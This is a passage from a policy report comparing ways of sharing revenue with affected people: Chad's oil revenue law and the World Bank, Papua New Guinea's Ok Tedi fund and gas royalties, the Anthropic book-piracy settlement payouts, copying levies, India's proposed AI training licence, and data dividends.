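- $10 for a Future Generations Fund
- $72 for priority sectors such as health, education, rural development and infrastructure
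- $4.50 for the oil-producing region around Doba
- $13.50 for the government to spend as it chose

The law treated the state's dividends from the project in much the same way but gave the region no share of them. It did not cover taxes on the oil companies, which began in 2006, though the Bank had not expected them until 2014.

The companies had to pay the royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London that the Bank could freeze. A committee in Chad, the Collège, checked spending proposals against the law. It had five official members and four from civil society, and it could not enforce its decisions.

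Déby gained influence over the Collège without changing the law. Many opposition parties boycotted the 2002 election, so his supporters controlled the choice of the Collège's two parliamentary members. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank and chose a new head of the supreme court, each of which also had a seat. Gould and Winters conclude that by 2004 he had influence over most of its members. The Collège still published a report that year criticising overpriced contracts and a lack of competitive bidding, but could not make the government act on it.

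Even so, the law had some effect while the sums were small. By December 2005 Chad had earned close to $400 million in royalties and dividends and had put $256 million into poverty-reduction projects, according to *Chad's Oil Troubles*, from the American think tank CFR. That is about 64%, not far below the 72% the law required for royalties.

### How the Bank lost its hold

| Period | What the Bank could withhold | What Chad could withhold |
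|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | Its participation, without which Exxon would not build | Permission to drill |
| 2000–03 | Loan instalments during construction | Little, because it wanted the oil to flow |
| 2004–05 | New loans and the money in the escrow account | Compliance with the law |
| Early 2006 | The same, until the companies stopped paying into the account | The oil itself |
| After September 2008 | Nothing connected with the pipeline | No longer needed to bargain |

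Economists call this loss of power after an investment an obsolescing bargain. Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, applied the idea to the World Bank. The Bank Group supplied only about 5% of the $6.5 billion the project had cost by 2008, but its approval was essential before construction. Once the pipeline was finished, the Bank Group could not withdraw that approval.

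Rising oil prices further weakened the Bank's position. The Bank had projected $15.25 a barrel, but the price averaged about $65 in 2004–07. Chad received almost $4.4 billion from oil between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the projection, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). Higher prices greatly increased the amount Chad could free up by breaking the law, while the loans it could lose stayed the same size.

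On 29 December 2005 Chad's parliament abolished the Future Generations Fund, which held $36 million, and added security, justice and territorial administration to the priority sectors, so military spending could now count as development spending. The government said it faced a budget crisis, and it also faced rebels based in Sudan. On 6 January 2006 the World Bank announced that it would withhold new loans and grants (Bretton Woods Project, *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad*, 2006). It also froze the escrow account.

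The freeze should have been the Bank's strongest means of pressure, because it withheld Chad's own oil money. But the companies stopped paying into the account for a time at Chad's request, and the Bank waived their obligation to pay. One person told the evaluators that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". The evaluators also mention unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise the project.

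In April the oil minister threatened to stop the flow of oil unless the Bank lifted the freeze or the companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. Mekay (2006) reported that the Bank backed down three days before the deadline. The threat was not obviously credible, since stopping the oil would also have hurt Chad. But American companies owned 65% of the project, and Gould and Winters write that the United States and France, both of which valued Déby as an ally, pressed the Bank to settle.

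The two sides signed a new agreement in July 2006. Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, a more ambitious target than the old one because it included taxes. Gould and Winters still consider the agreement a surrender, since it gave Déby much more freedom to spend the oil revenue, including on the security services. The evaluators also thought it had little chance of success, because the Bank now had less power to enforce it. In 2007 Chad spent about 58% of its budget on the priority sectors.

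In September 2008 Chad repaid the last $65.7 million it owed on the pipeline programme. Accounts differ on who proposed this. The evaluators, who had access to the Bank's files, say that the Bank first raised the possibility in March and formally asked for repayment in August. Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, says that Chad offered to repay early and that the Bank accepted to avoid a long dispute. Chad's oil revenue exceeded $1.8 billion that year, so the debt equalled about two weeks of that revenue. Once Chad had repaid it, the Bank had no further say in how the country spent its oil money.

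### What Chad's oil money bought

Chad extended its paved roads from 300 kilometres in 2001 to 1,200 in 2008. It also built wells, and the share of people with access to clean water rose from 34% to 48% between 2000 and 2007. Infant mortality did not improve. The government built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres, but the evaluators expected them to provide no service for years because they lacked staff, equipment and medicines. A block of primary classrooms paid for with oil revenue cost about $64,000, twice as much as one paid for from the rest of the state budget.

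The Bank's conditions contributed to this waste. They set a minimum percentage for spending on each group of sectors, so an overpriced clinic with no nurse counted in full towards the target. Contractors with ties to the president profited from money that the government reported as poverty reduction.

Sources disagree most about the producing region's share. Gould and Winters write that Déby cut it in 2006, and that earlier money had gone to only seven projects, with 39% going to a stadium. The evaluators say the government kept the share in place. They list 66 projects and about $110 million allocated between 2005 and 2008, of which the regional committee had spent almost 80%. The stadium cost about 4% of that allocation. The evaluators' yearly figures run to 2008, so they are better evidence of whether payments continued. Gould and Winters may be right about the first projects, and the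 evaluators also found political interference and too little consultation with villages.

Chad's military spending rose from about $14 million in 2000 to about $315 million in 2009. Gould and Winters conclude that the World Bank may have done Chadians irreparable harm by helping to bring the oil to market, because this gave a repressive government the means to buy arms. The evaluators reply that higher oil prices would have led companies to build the pipeline a year or two later anyway, probably with less money going to social spending. This is plausible, but nobody knew in 2000 how far prices would rise, and Exxon had refused to build without the Bank.

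### Ok Tedi's shares and savings

The Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea's Western Province discharged waste into the Ok Tedi and Fly rivers for years, killing fish and damaging forests and gardens downstream. BHP, the Australian company that held 52% of the mine, wanted to leave. The Singapore High Court's *2019 SGHC 68* (2019) explains that BHP and the Papua New Guinean state set up PNG Sustainable Development Program (PNGSDP) in Singapore in October 2001 to receive BHP's shares. BHP transferred the shares in 2002, and the government gave the company legal protection against further claims over the damage.

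PNGSDP's founding documents require it to promote the welfare of the people of Papua New Guinea, "particularly those of the Western Province", but do not give a separate share to the villages that the mine's waste harmed. The company put about two-thirds of the dividends it received into a Long Term Fund, which was meant to keep paying for development after the mine closed, and spent the rest on current projects.

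By 2013 PNGSDP owned about 63% of the mine. Prime Minister Peter O'Neill's government complained that BHP still had too much influence over it, and in September Parliament cancelled PNGSDP's shares without compensation and issued new ones to the state. PNGSDP went to international arbitration, but the tribunal ruled in 2015 that it had no jurisdiction. The government later assigned a third of the mine to the provincial government and local communities.

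Parliament could not cancel the investments that PNGSDP held abroad, so the government sued in Singapore in 2014. It claimed that an agreement gave it the right to supervise PNGSDP and that the company held its assets on a charitable trust. The assets were worth US$1.4 billion, according to Business Advantage PNG's *Papua New Guinea state loses US$1.4 billion PNGSDP legal battle*. In April 2019 the High Court found neither an agreement nor a trust and ruled that the state had "failed entirely", as RNZ's *PNG loses Singapore court battle* (2019) reported.

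The Court of Appeal dismissed the state's appeal in 2020. Dentons Rodyk (2020), the law firm that represented PNGSDP, quotes the judges as calling the company's documents "a finely calibrated arrangement, the product of extensive care and deliberation". According to Loop PNG, the government responded that the judges had also found its case intuitively appealing. The National's *Court dismisses Govt's appeal* reports PNGSDP as saying that the money both sides spent on more than six years of litigation could have been much better spent on development.

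Representatives of communities that the mine had harmed also sued PNGSDP, arguing that it had a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their interests. The Court of Appeal upheld a decision to strike out their claim, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore Court of Appeal finds that company set up to promote sustainable* (2023). The independence that kept the money from the government also left these communities without this way to hold the company to account.

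PNGSDP is now a development charity with a large investment portfolio. In 2023–25 it earned about $632 million and spent $184 million, or 29% of that income, according to Kroll's *Independent Review* (2026), which PNGSDP commissioned. It did not draw on the fund's capital, and its investments returned almost 12% a year. The income and rate of return imply an average portfolio of roughly $1.8 billion. Administration cost less than 5% of income, below the 15% limit in the company's rules.

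Most of the capital must stay invested until the mine closes. This protects later generations, but people who have lived with the damage since the 1980s may die before most of the money reaches their province.

PNGSDP pays for clinics, distance schooling and farming projects, and says that its flying health teams reached more than 90,000 people in 2025. It also claims in its annual reports that malaria cases have fallen 76% since 2022, though nobody has compared this with a similar area outside the programme. Kroll could not reliably assess the effect of the projects. Its reviewers visited no sites and interviewed only two residents of Western Province, both members of PNGSDP's own advisory council. They found that PNGSDP had followed its rules, which is good evidence about the safety of the money but much weaker evidence about how far the province has benefited.

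### How much resource money officials take

Researchers have tried to measure elite capture across many countries and towns. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (2017), Andersen, Johannesen, Lassen and Paltseva compared changes in countries' oil income with the deposits their residents held in tax havens. Oil prices mostly move for reasons outside any one producer's control, so a jump in deposits after a jump in prices suggests that part of the windfall went abroad.

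Deposits rose after oil windfalls only in countries with weak checks on the government. In autocracies, about 15% of the windfall ended up in these accounts. At that rate, about $660 million of Chad's $4.4 billion would have ended up there, but the estimate is an average and does not show what happened in any one country. The true diversion could be larger, because the figures miss property and money held through shell companies registered elsewhere. It could also be smaller, if some of the deposits belonged to firms that had earned the money lawfully.

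Brazil provides evidence from within one democracy. Local governments there receive oil royalties, and much of the oil comes from offshore fields that employ few local people. Caselli and Michaels, in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), could therefore separate the effect of the money from that of the oil industry. Towns with more oil received more revenue and reported spending more on schools, health, housing and transport. But surveys and official records showed that public services, infrastructure and household incomes improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

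Some of the missing money may have gone to officials. Caselli and Michaels found that municipal employees' houses grew larger in oil-rich towns while other residents' houses did not, and that federal police operations were more common in the towns with the most oil. Waste could also explain part of the gap, since a badly run project can cost a lot without anyone stealing.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) provides a cleaner test. Brazil's federal government pays towns according to population brackets. A town of 10,189 people qualifies for about a third more than a town of 10,188 in the same state, although the two should otherwise be alike. The researchers compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, using random federal audits to measure corruption. They estimated that a 10% increase in transfers raised the incidence of serious corruption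 by about 7 percentage points, or 16%. Mayors of towns that received more money also faced less educated opponents.

The transfers in this test were ordinary federal money, so the problem does not depend on oil. It can arise whenever officials receive revenue that does not come from local taxes. Audits and elections in Brazil did not prevent it, though they made it possible to detect.

### Gas royalties without a list of landowners

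Payments can also stall because it is unclear who should receive them. Papua New Guinea began exporting liquefied gas in 2014 from a project led by ExxonMobil. The law entitled customary landowners to part of the royalties and to a stake in the project, but the government had not settled which clans owned the land above the gas fields, along the pipeline and around the processing plant. It held the money in its own accounts while officials and mediators worked through the claims. Villagers near the plant waited about three years for their first royalties, and many landowners around the Hides gas field in the highlands waited much longer.

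Identifying the landowners owed royalties is hard because clans hold most land by custom, without registered boundaries. A person in the highlands may be able to claim membership of several clans through different ancestors. The prospect of royalties also gives people a reason to revive old claims or form new groups, so the number of claimants can grow while officials are counting them. Quickly paying whoever signed the original agreement would risk rewarding self-appointed leaders. Officials lose nothing by waiting, but families may live beside the project for years without receiving any money.

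Alaska avoids this problem by paying residents, whom it can identify without deciding who owned the oil. Papua New Guinea could have listed the clans before the companies built the project, when the government still had a reason to finish because investors were waiting. Once the gas was flowing, exports no longer depended on a completed list.

The investors' own terms have lasted much better. Under an agreement signed in 2008, the project may keep deducting the cost of its equipment from its taxable income at 10% a year until it earns a 17% return. The government has complained about this clause but honoured it. PNG Treasury's *2025 Mid Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook Report* (2025) estimates that the clause cost the state K1.5 billion in 2025, mentions other estimates of K2.4 billion, and puts the potential total through 2028 at K9.6 billion.

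### Whether any outside condition could have held

The Bank's evaluators mainly blame Chad's government. They argue that without real commitment from the country's leaders, neither a different design nor closer supervision would have achieved the programme's aims. The Bank has an interest in this conclusion because it moves the blame elsewhere, though the evaluators also rated the Bank's own performance "moderately unsatisfactory". Gould and Winters, writing from outside the Bank, similarly argue in *Betting on oil* that donors are unlikely to create good government in undemocratic states by attaching conditions to resource projects.

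Outside conditions can sometimes bind a state, however. Papua New Guinea has kept an expensive tax promise to gas companies, probably because the companies had an enforceable contract and the government wanted more gas projects. Landowners in the same country had neither advantage.

Chad's government risked little by breaking its word. It could repay the pipeline loans with two weeks' revenue, and Crisis Group notes that the Bank, after suspending its aid programmes, resumed them in 2009. Gould and Winters counted only one new Bank project in Chad between 2007 and August 2010, but this was a small loss to a government that now earned more than a billion dollars a year from oil.

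A lasting penalty would have had to reach the oil money. For example, the contracts could have obliged every buyer to pay into the London account and barred the companies and the Bank from waiving the rule. Chad could still have stopped the oil, but only by giving up its main source of income. Nobody tried this, so it is uncertain whether Déby would have accepted it in 1999 or kept to it later. He might have invited Chinese firms to take over the fields, and Chevron and Petronas knew in 2006 that such firms were ready to replace them.

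A penalty's size also matters less if the enforcer does not want to use it. The Bank had the power to freeze Chad's money but gave it up after four months, as two powerful governments urged it to settle. Singapore's judges, by contrast, did not need oil, military allies or good relations with Port Moresby to decide a company law case.

Ok Tedi is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. PNGSDP owned both the mine shares and the foreign investments, and the government of Papua New Guinea wanted both. It got the shares, which its own parliament could cancel, but not the investments, which it could reach only through a court in Singapore. The location of the assets therefore made a large difference, and a foundation holding shares in an AI company would face a similar risk from the legislature of the country where that company is registered. But Singapore could protect only money that had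 already left Papua New Guinea. Most of Chad's oil was still underground, and each year's revenue depended on the government's continued cooperation.

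## The Anthropic book settlement and compulsory licences for training

The largest payment authors have received from an AI company also came through a court. Payments from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit over pirated books began reaching the owners of about 450,000 titles in November 2026. Meanwhile, publishers have sold AI companies access to their catalogues, and an Indian government committee has proposed that every AI developer pay a fixed share of its revenue.

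### What Anthropic paid for

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, alleging that it had downloaded more than seven million books from LibGen and PiLiMi, two online libraries of pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was "fair use", an exception in US copyright law that permits some unauthorised copying (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library out of pirated copies, which left the company facing a trial over damages. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025.

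The payment therefore depends on how Anthropic got the books. Buying one copy of each of the 482,460 works in the settlement at $20 would have cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. The settlement also includes Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it has sold. That statement was never tested at trial, but it is another reason not to read the $1.5 billion as a price for training.

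The owners gave up their claims over both the downloads and past training. After Alsup's ruling, the training claims were worth little in his court. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, owners can still sue over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025 and over its models' output. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

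The sum comes to $3,109 for each listed work. At trial, a jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 a work for ordinary or wilful infringement, for a total of $362 million to $72 billion. Some authors objected that they were settling for about 2% of the maximum. But with an even chance of winning, they could have expected more from a trial only if the average award exceeded $6,200 a work, and the most common award in copyright cases is $750. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, added that courts might strike down an enormous verdict as unconstitutional. She approved the deal on 20 July 2026.

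### How the money reaches an author

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the numbers that booksellers and Amazon use to identify titles. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The claims administrator wrote to nearly 595,000 possible owners, using addresses from writers' groups, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). They eventually claimed 449,731 works, or 93%. The unclaimed money does not go back to Anthropic, so each claimed work gets about $208 more than if every work had been claimed.

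| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments, before interest | $1,500.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101.6 million |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2.6 million |
| Reserve for administration and other costs | −$18.2 million |
| Awards to the three lead authors ($15,000 each) | −$0.05 million |
| Left for owners | $1,377.5 million |
| For each claimed work | $3,063 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure would be a windfall for about 34,000 hours of work, including hours not yet worked. She multiplied the lawyers' usual hourly rates by 3.75 and awarded $101.6 million, which is still nearly $3,000 an hour. Awarding that instead of $187.5 million left about $191 more for the owners of each claimed work. All deductions take 8% of the fund, or $272 a work.

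For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the award equally unless their contract says otherwise. According to the Authors Guild, co-authors divide the author's half between them. Self-published authors and those who have recovered their rights keep the whole award. Textbooks and professional books have no default split, so their authors have to rely on their contracts. A publisher with 10,000 titles in the settlement would receive about $15 million from equal splits.

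Some writers don't own the copyright in their work because they wrote under work-for-hire contracts, which made the publisher the legal author. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed works this way. It could have kept roughly $1.2 million but is passing the money on to the writers, as Girdwood (2026) reported in *D&D writers secure Wizards of the Coast's full share*. Other writers for hire depend on their publishers choosing to do the same.

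By late August 2026 Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion into the settlement fund, and Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) put the first payment at $2,203.56 a work, including interest. Payments began to arrive in the week of 23 November, 27 months after Bartz sued. Two groups of lawyers left out of the judge's fee award have appealed, but appeals over fees alone do not delay payments to copyright owners. The last $450 million was due by September 2027 or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event, whichever came first. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which moved the deadline up to about 19 December, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). By then the author of a conventionally published book should be owed about $1,570 in all.

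The listing brought the payment forward by nine months but did not increase it. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) gives the size of the share offering, and the whole settlement equals less than 2% of it. Because the sum was fixed, authors were protected if Anthropic failed to grow but got none of the gain when it grew. The fixed sum also made the promise easy to keep, because the company could easily afford the last instalment when it fell due and a judge could enforce the contract.

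Disagreements between authors and publishers delay some payments. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the administrator leaves contested works out of the first round of payments, and a neutral lawyer appointed by the court decides the case if the owners cannot agree. Nobody can appeal the lawyer's decision. Faisal reports that many publishers are contesting authors' shares of out-of-print books, often claiming rights that the authors believe have reverted to them.

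### Books that did not qualify

The settlement covers fewer than 500,000 works, although the pirate libraries held about seven million copies, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*. Duplicates explain part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from the registration rule, which excluded authors whose publishers had not registered their books in time. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that foreign writers fared worse, because most countries protect books without registration and their publishers had less reason to register in the United States. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to expand the list of covered works.

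Martínez-Olguín refused, reasoning that owners outside the list had given nothing up and could still bring their own cases. This is correct, but their cases are weaker. US law generally denies statutory damages to anyone who registered a work after the infringement began, unless the owner registered soon after publication. An unregistered author would have to prove an actual loss, which might be the price of a single copy, and few lawyers would take such a case. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, and the judge ruled that they had no standing.

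Language was also an obstacle. An author in Mexico heard of the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline, and said she had received no Spanish translation of the notice. A stroke then delayed her request to opt out until the end of March. The judge granted it, but refused the same request from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer who had received several notices and could read them.

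The rules also left out everyone whose work was not a book, including journalists, illustrators, programmers and people who write on web forums. Some objectors asked for a continuing licence scheme or for Claude to credit its sources. The judge said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

### What publishers sold, and what writers got

AI companies have also bought permission from copyright owners who never sued. News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from two AI deals that year, and Taylor & Francis expected about $75 million.

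Writers' shares depended on contracts they had signed before anyone thought of training data. Staff reporters at newspapers usually don't own their articles, so they have no legal claim to a licence fee unless a union wins one, as at Le Monde. Wiley said it would pay academic authors the royalties in their contracts and did not let them opt out. If a publisher receives $1,000 for a monograph, an author with a 10% royalty gets $100, compared with $500 under an equal split.

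In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors of selected older non-fiction books for permission before licensing their work to an AI company. It offered them $2,500 each for a three-year licence, half of what the company paid for the title. The payment is about $930 more than an author will receive from the Anthropic settlement for a similar book, and the author can negotiate again when the licence expires. But the offer went only to authors whose books the AI company wanted.

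It may seem odd that anyone pays for a licence when a judge has ruled that training is fair use. A rough limit on what a developer will pay for one book is

$$P \le c + a + p\,d.$$

Here $c$ is the price of a lawful copy, $a$ is the value of getting it as a clean file with the publisher's cooperation, $p$ is the chance that a court will later make the developer pay for training, and $d$ is the amount it would have to pay. With $c$ at $20, $a$ at zero and $d$ at $3,000, a developer will pay up to $320 if it puts $p$ at 10%, and up to $1,520 if it puts $p$ at 50%. HarperCollins got $5,000 a title, so its customer must have valued the files highly or feared damages well above $3,000.

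The formula also explains why news publishers do better than most novelists. A newspaper publishes new articles every hour, many behind a paywall, and a chatbot needs them to answer questions about today's events, whereas anyone can buy a ten-year-old novel second-hand.

Much of an author's bargaining power therefore depends on $p$, which the courts have left uncertain. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, in a case that 13 authors had brought against Meta. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for the originals. The authors lost largely because they had presented too little evidence of this harm. Neither ruling binds other courts, and because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's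 $1.5bn book piracy settlement* also notes that the deal sets no precedent. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) counts dozens of similar cases. In November 2026 another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

A victory for piracy claims does little for $p$. It teaches developers to buy their copies, which costs them $c$.

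### How levies on copying divided their money

Legislators faced a similar problem when tape recorders reached ordinary homes, because songwriters could not find out who was copying their records or bill them for it. In 1965 West Germany allowed private copying and put a levy on the recorders. Manufacturers paid it, and collecting societies, which license works and gather royalties for many owners, shared out the money. Many other European countries followed.

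The United States adopted a narrower version in 1992, with a levy of 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank digital media. Congress wrote the division into the law. Out of each $100:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owners of the recordings, usually record companies | $38.40 |
| Featured performers | $25.60 |
| Songwriters | $16.67 |
| Music publishers | $16.67 |
| Session musicians and backing singers | $2.67 |

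Performers and writers together got about 45%, and companies got the rest. A fixed formula prevents a record company from using its stronger position to bargain down a singer's share.

But the American levy raised little money. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that a portable MP3 player was not a "digital audio recording device" under the Act, partly because it copied from a computer, which the Act did not cover either. People moved their copying to machines outside the definition. A levy on "AI models" could also raise little if developers sell advertising, consulting or robots and attribute little revenue to the model inside.

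European authors had to fight publishers over the proceeds. Belgium gave publishers half of its compensation for photocopying. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Hewlett-Packard and the collecting society Reprobel, that a country could not do this if the publishers had no duty to let authors benefit. Germany's highest civil court ruled similarly in 2016 on VG Wort, the German writers' society, which then had to reclaim money from publishers. The EU changed the law in 2019 to let countries give publishers a share again, and Germany now reserves at least two-thirds for authors by default.

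Collecting societies also need a rule for dividing money among writers, and they rarely know who copied what. For online articles, VG Wort asks writers to embed an invisible counter in the page and pays for texts that enough people open. Readership is only a rough proxy for copying, but a training levy would probably need a proxy too, since nobody can yet reliably measure one book's influence on a model.

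Some of the money never goes to individuals. France spends a quarter of its private-copying levy on concerts, festivals and training for artists, and Austria has reserved half for social and cultural purposes. These grants help performers who would have received only a few euros each, but the people who award them gain influence over who benefits.

### India's mandatory licence

In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that applies the levy model to AI. The committee had considered letting developers train freely, with or without an opt-out for owners, and also leaving the matter to voluntary deals. It rejected these options and proposed a compulsory licence. The scheme would work as follows:

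1. A developer may train on any copyrighted work that it has lawfully accessed, and the owner can't refuse.
2. Once the developer sells a product based on the model, it owes a percentage of its global revenue from that product. Companies that trained their models before the law would owe it too.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage, and the courts can review it.
4. A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, collects the money.
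5. The collective passes it to collecting societies for each type of work, which pay creators who have registered, including people who are not members of a society.

The levy would be charged on revenue, so a developer that loses money would still owe it. It would also be compulsory, which would avoid the free-riding that left the Cali Fund nearly empty.

Nasscom, the main association of Indian technology companies, sat on the committee and dissented. It compared the licence to a tax on innovation and wanted a general right to train on lawfully accessed material unless the owner opts out. Under the licence, start-ups would owe money from their first sale, however small their margins, although a threshold like the Cali Fund's could exempt them.

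The global base is a more serious difficulty. If India took 1% of a developer's worldwide revenue and 20 other countries copied the idea, the developer would owe 21%. A developer can also leave. Let $s$ be the share of its revenue that comes from India, $m$ its profit margin there and $r$ the levy rate. Leaving costs it $m s$ of its global revenue in lost profit, so a company that thinks only of this year's profit stays if

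$$r \le m\,s.$$

A developer that earned 3% of its revenue in India at a 20% margin would stay there only if a levy on its global revenue were 0.6% or less. In practice developers would tolerate more, because India has a vast number of users who may pay later. If the levy applied only to Indian revenue, the developer would stay at any levy rate up to 20%, but the levy would raise much less than the same rate on global revenue.

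Creators object that a compulsory licence would take away their right to refuse. A novelist who doesn't want a machine to imitate her would have to accept a royalty instead, and a music label that already sells licences could no longer hold out for a better price. Most of the Australian authors in Liang and colleagues' survey would not have sold at any price. Defenders of the scheme can answer that the right to refuse is of little use to a writer who cannot detect the copying or afford a lawsuit. That is a good answer for most individual writers, but not for large labels, which can detect copying and afford to sue.

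Independent writers and illustrators also risk having little say in how the collective divides the pool if they lack a strong society to represent them, because its members would be organisations. Registration could exclude people, as it did in the Anthropic settlement, though here a writer could register after the training had taken place.

The department accepted comments on the paper into February 2026. The working paper has no legal force, and India's parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before any developer owed payment.

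Collecting societies in Sweden and Britain have turned to voluntary licences. Stim, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a collective licence for AI music companies in September 2025. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has been preparing one for text, aimed at authors and publishers too small to negotiate alone. Rightsholders can still refuse under these licences, but only developers that agree to buy one have to pay. Brazil's Senate went further in December 2024 and passed a bill that would make commercial developers pay for protected works in their training data. The bill then went to the lower house.

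### Lawsuit, licence or levy

| | Lawsuit (Anthropic) | Private licence (HarperCollins) | Levy (India's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be paid | Owners of 449,731 claimed works | Authors of the titles the buyer chose | Anyone who registers a work |
| Author's payment | About $1,570 for a trade book | $2,500 for three years | Unknown until officials set a rate |
| Cost of collection | $272 a work | Negotiation, too expensive for one short text | The collective's running costs |
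| Certainty | Low until the settlement, high afterwards | High until the contract ends | High once in force, if the revenue base holds |
| Grows with AI revenue | No | Only if the contract provides for it | Yes |

A levy would cost much less per recipient than the lawsuit did, but would pay each one much less. Suppose a levy raised $200 million a year, the collecting bodies kept 15%, and creators had registered ten million works. Collection would cost $3 a work, and each work would earn $17. The lawsuit cost about 90 times as much per work, but that was only 8% of the money because the award for each book was so large. An author of one registered book would need about 90 years of levy payments to match the Anthropic payment.

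The comparison changes for people the lawsuit excluded. A blogger with 200 registered articles would get $3,400 a year from the same levy if the collective counted each article as a work. If it paid by length instead, most of that money would go to authors of books. Whoever writes the distribution rules would therefore largely decide who gains, and established societies, which already have staff and lawyers, are likely to have the most influence over those rules.

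A levy also would not replace all lawsuits. India's licence covers only works that the developer has lawfully accessed, so a company that downloaded a pirate library would still face a claim for infringement. Authors could then receive damages for the piracy and royalties for the training, whereas the Anthropic settlement paid only for the piracy.

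## Data dividends and the measurement of each person's contribution

Authors could claim $3,109 a work from the Anthropic settlement because each book had a registered owner and a publisher that could be contacted. Most people whose data trains AI have no registered ownership of it and no publisher. A data dividend would pay ordinary internet users for the posts, reviews, clicks and photographs that companies use to build products. Its supporters disagree about whether to pay everyone the same amount or to pay each person according to how much their data contributed.

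### Data as labour

The best-known academic version of the idea is a 2018 paper by Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* Its authors include the economist Glen Weyl and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had argued in a 2013 book that users should be paid. Both were then at Microsoft. They object that technology companies treat user data as capital the companies created, when users did much of the work. The team's summary for Brookings, *Should we treat data as labor?*, gives tagging a friend in a picture and reviewing a barbershop as examples of this work.

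Their economic argument is that a few large platforms buy nearly all the data, a situation economists call monopsony. Suppose a platform gets posts from 100 million users for nothing, and could get much better data from five million of them by paying $10 each, or $50 million in total. If the other 95 million demanded the same payment, the cost would rise to $1 billion, so the platform keeps paying nothing and accepts worse data. The team proposed three counterweights: more competition, a "minimum data wage", and data labour unions that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data.

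Better pay can improve future data but not a restaurant review from 2015, so a claim to payment for old data has to rest on fairness. A platform can reply that it compensated users with a free service. It is hard to say whether that compensation was fair, because users never had a chance to bargain over it.

### From Newsom's speech to royalty checks

In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He had asked his aides for a proposal but gave no hint about whether he wanted a tax, a refund or something else, according to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*.

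The California Data Dividends Working Group, made up of academics and practitioners, responded with its *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020), which advised against paying individuals. The paper argued that AI learns from patterns across many people's records, so data is "our data" and its value belongs to people collectively. Under its proposal, California would tax companies according to how heavily they depended on personal data and spend the money on education, public wifi and savings schemes. Newsom's initiative "never took off", Daros writes in *Brazilians will soon be able to sell their digital data*.

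In 2023, Raghavan and Schneier proposed equal payments funded by a fee on AI output. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, published on Schneier on Security, suggests starting the fee at $0.001 per generated word and predicts payments of a couple of hundred dollars a person each year. Paying $200 to each of about 340 million Americans would take $68 billion a year, which means collecting the fee on 68 trillion words. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it charged about six cents for 750 words of output. The fee on those words would have been 75 cents, more than twelve times the price. Developers would have had to raise their prices enormously, and users would have asked for far fewer words.

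Brazil tried letting citizens sell their data instead of taxing its use. In April 2025 the state technology company Dataprev (2025) announced "data savings accounts", built with the Californian firm DrumWave, to let citizens control and profit from their personal data. In the first pilot, a small group would use data wallets to obtain payroll loans, according to Slashdot's *Brazil Tests Letting Citizens Earn Money From Data in Their Digital Footprint*. Pedro Bastos of the research group Data Privacy Brazil objected that treating data as an economic asset undermines the logic of protecting it. The California group had also warned, as Hanley and colleagues later did for brain data, that poor people would sell their privacy. The pilot raises this concern because borrowers who urgently need a loan are in a weak position to refuse.

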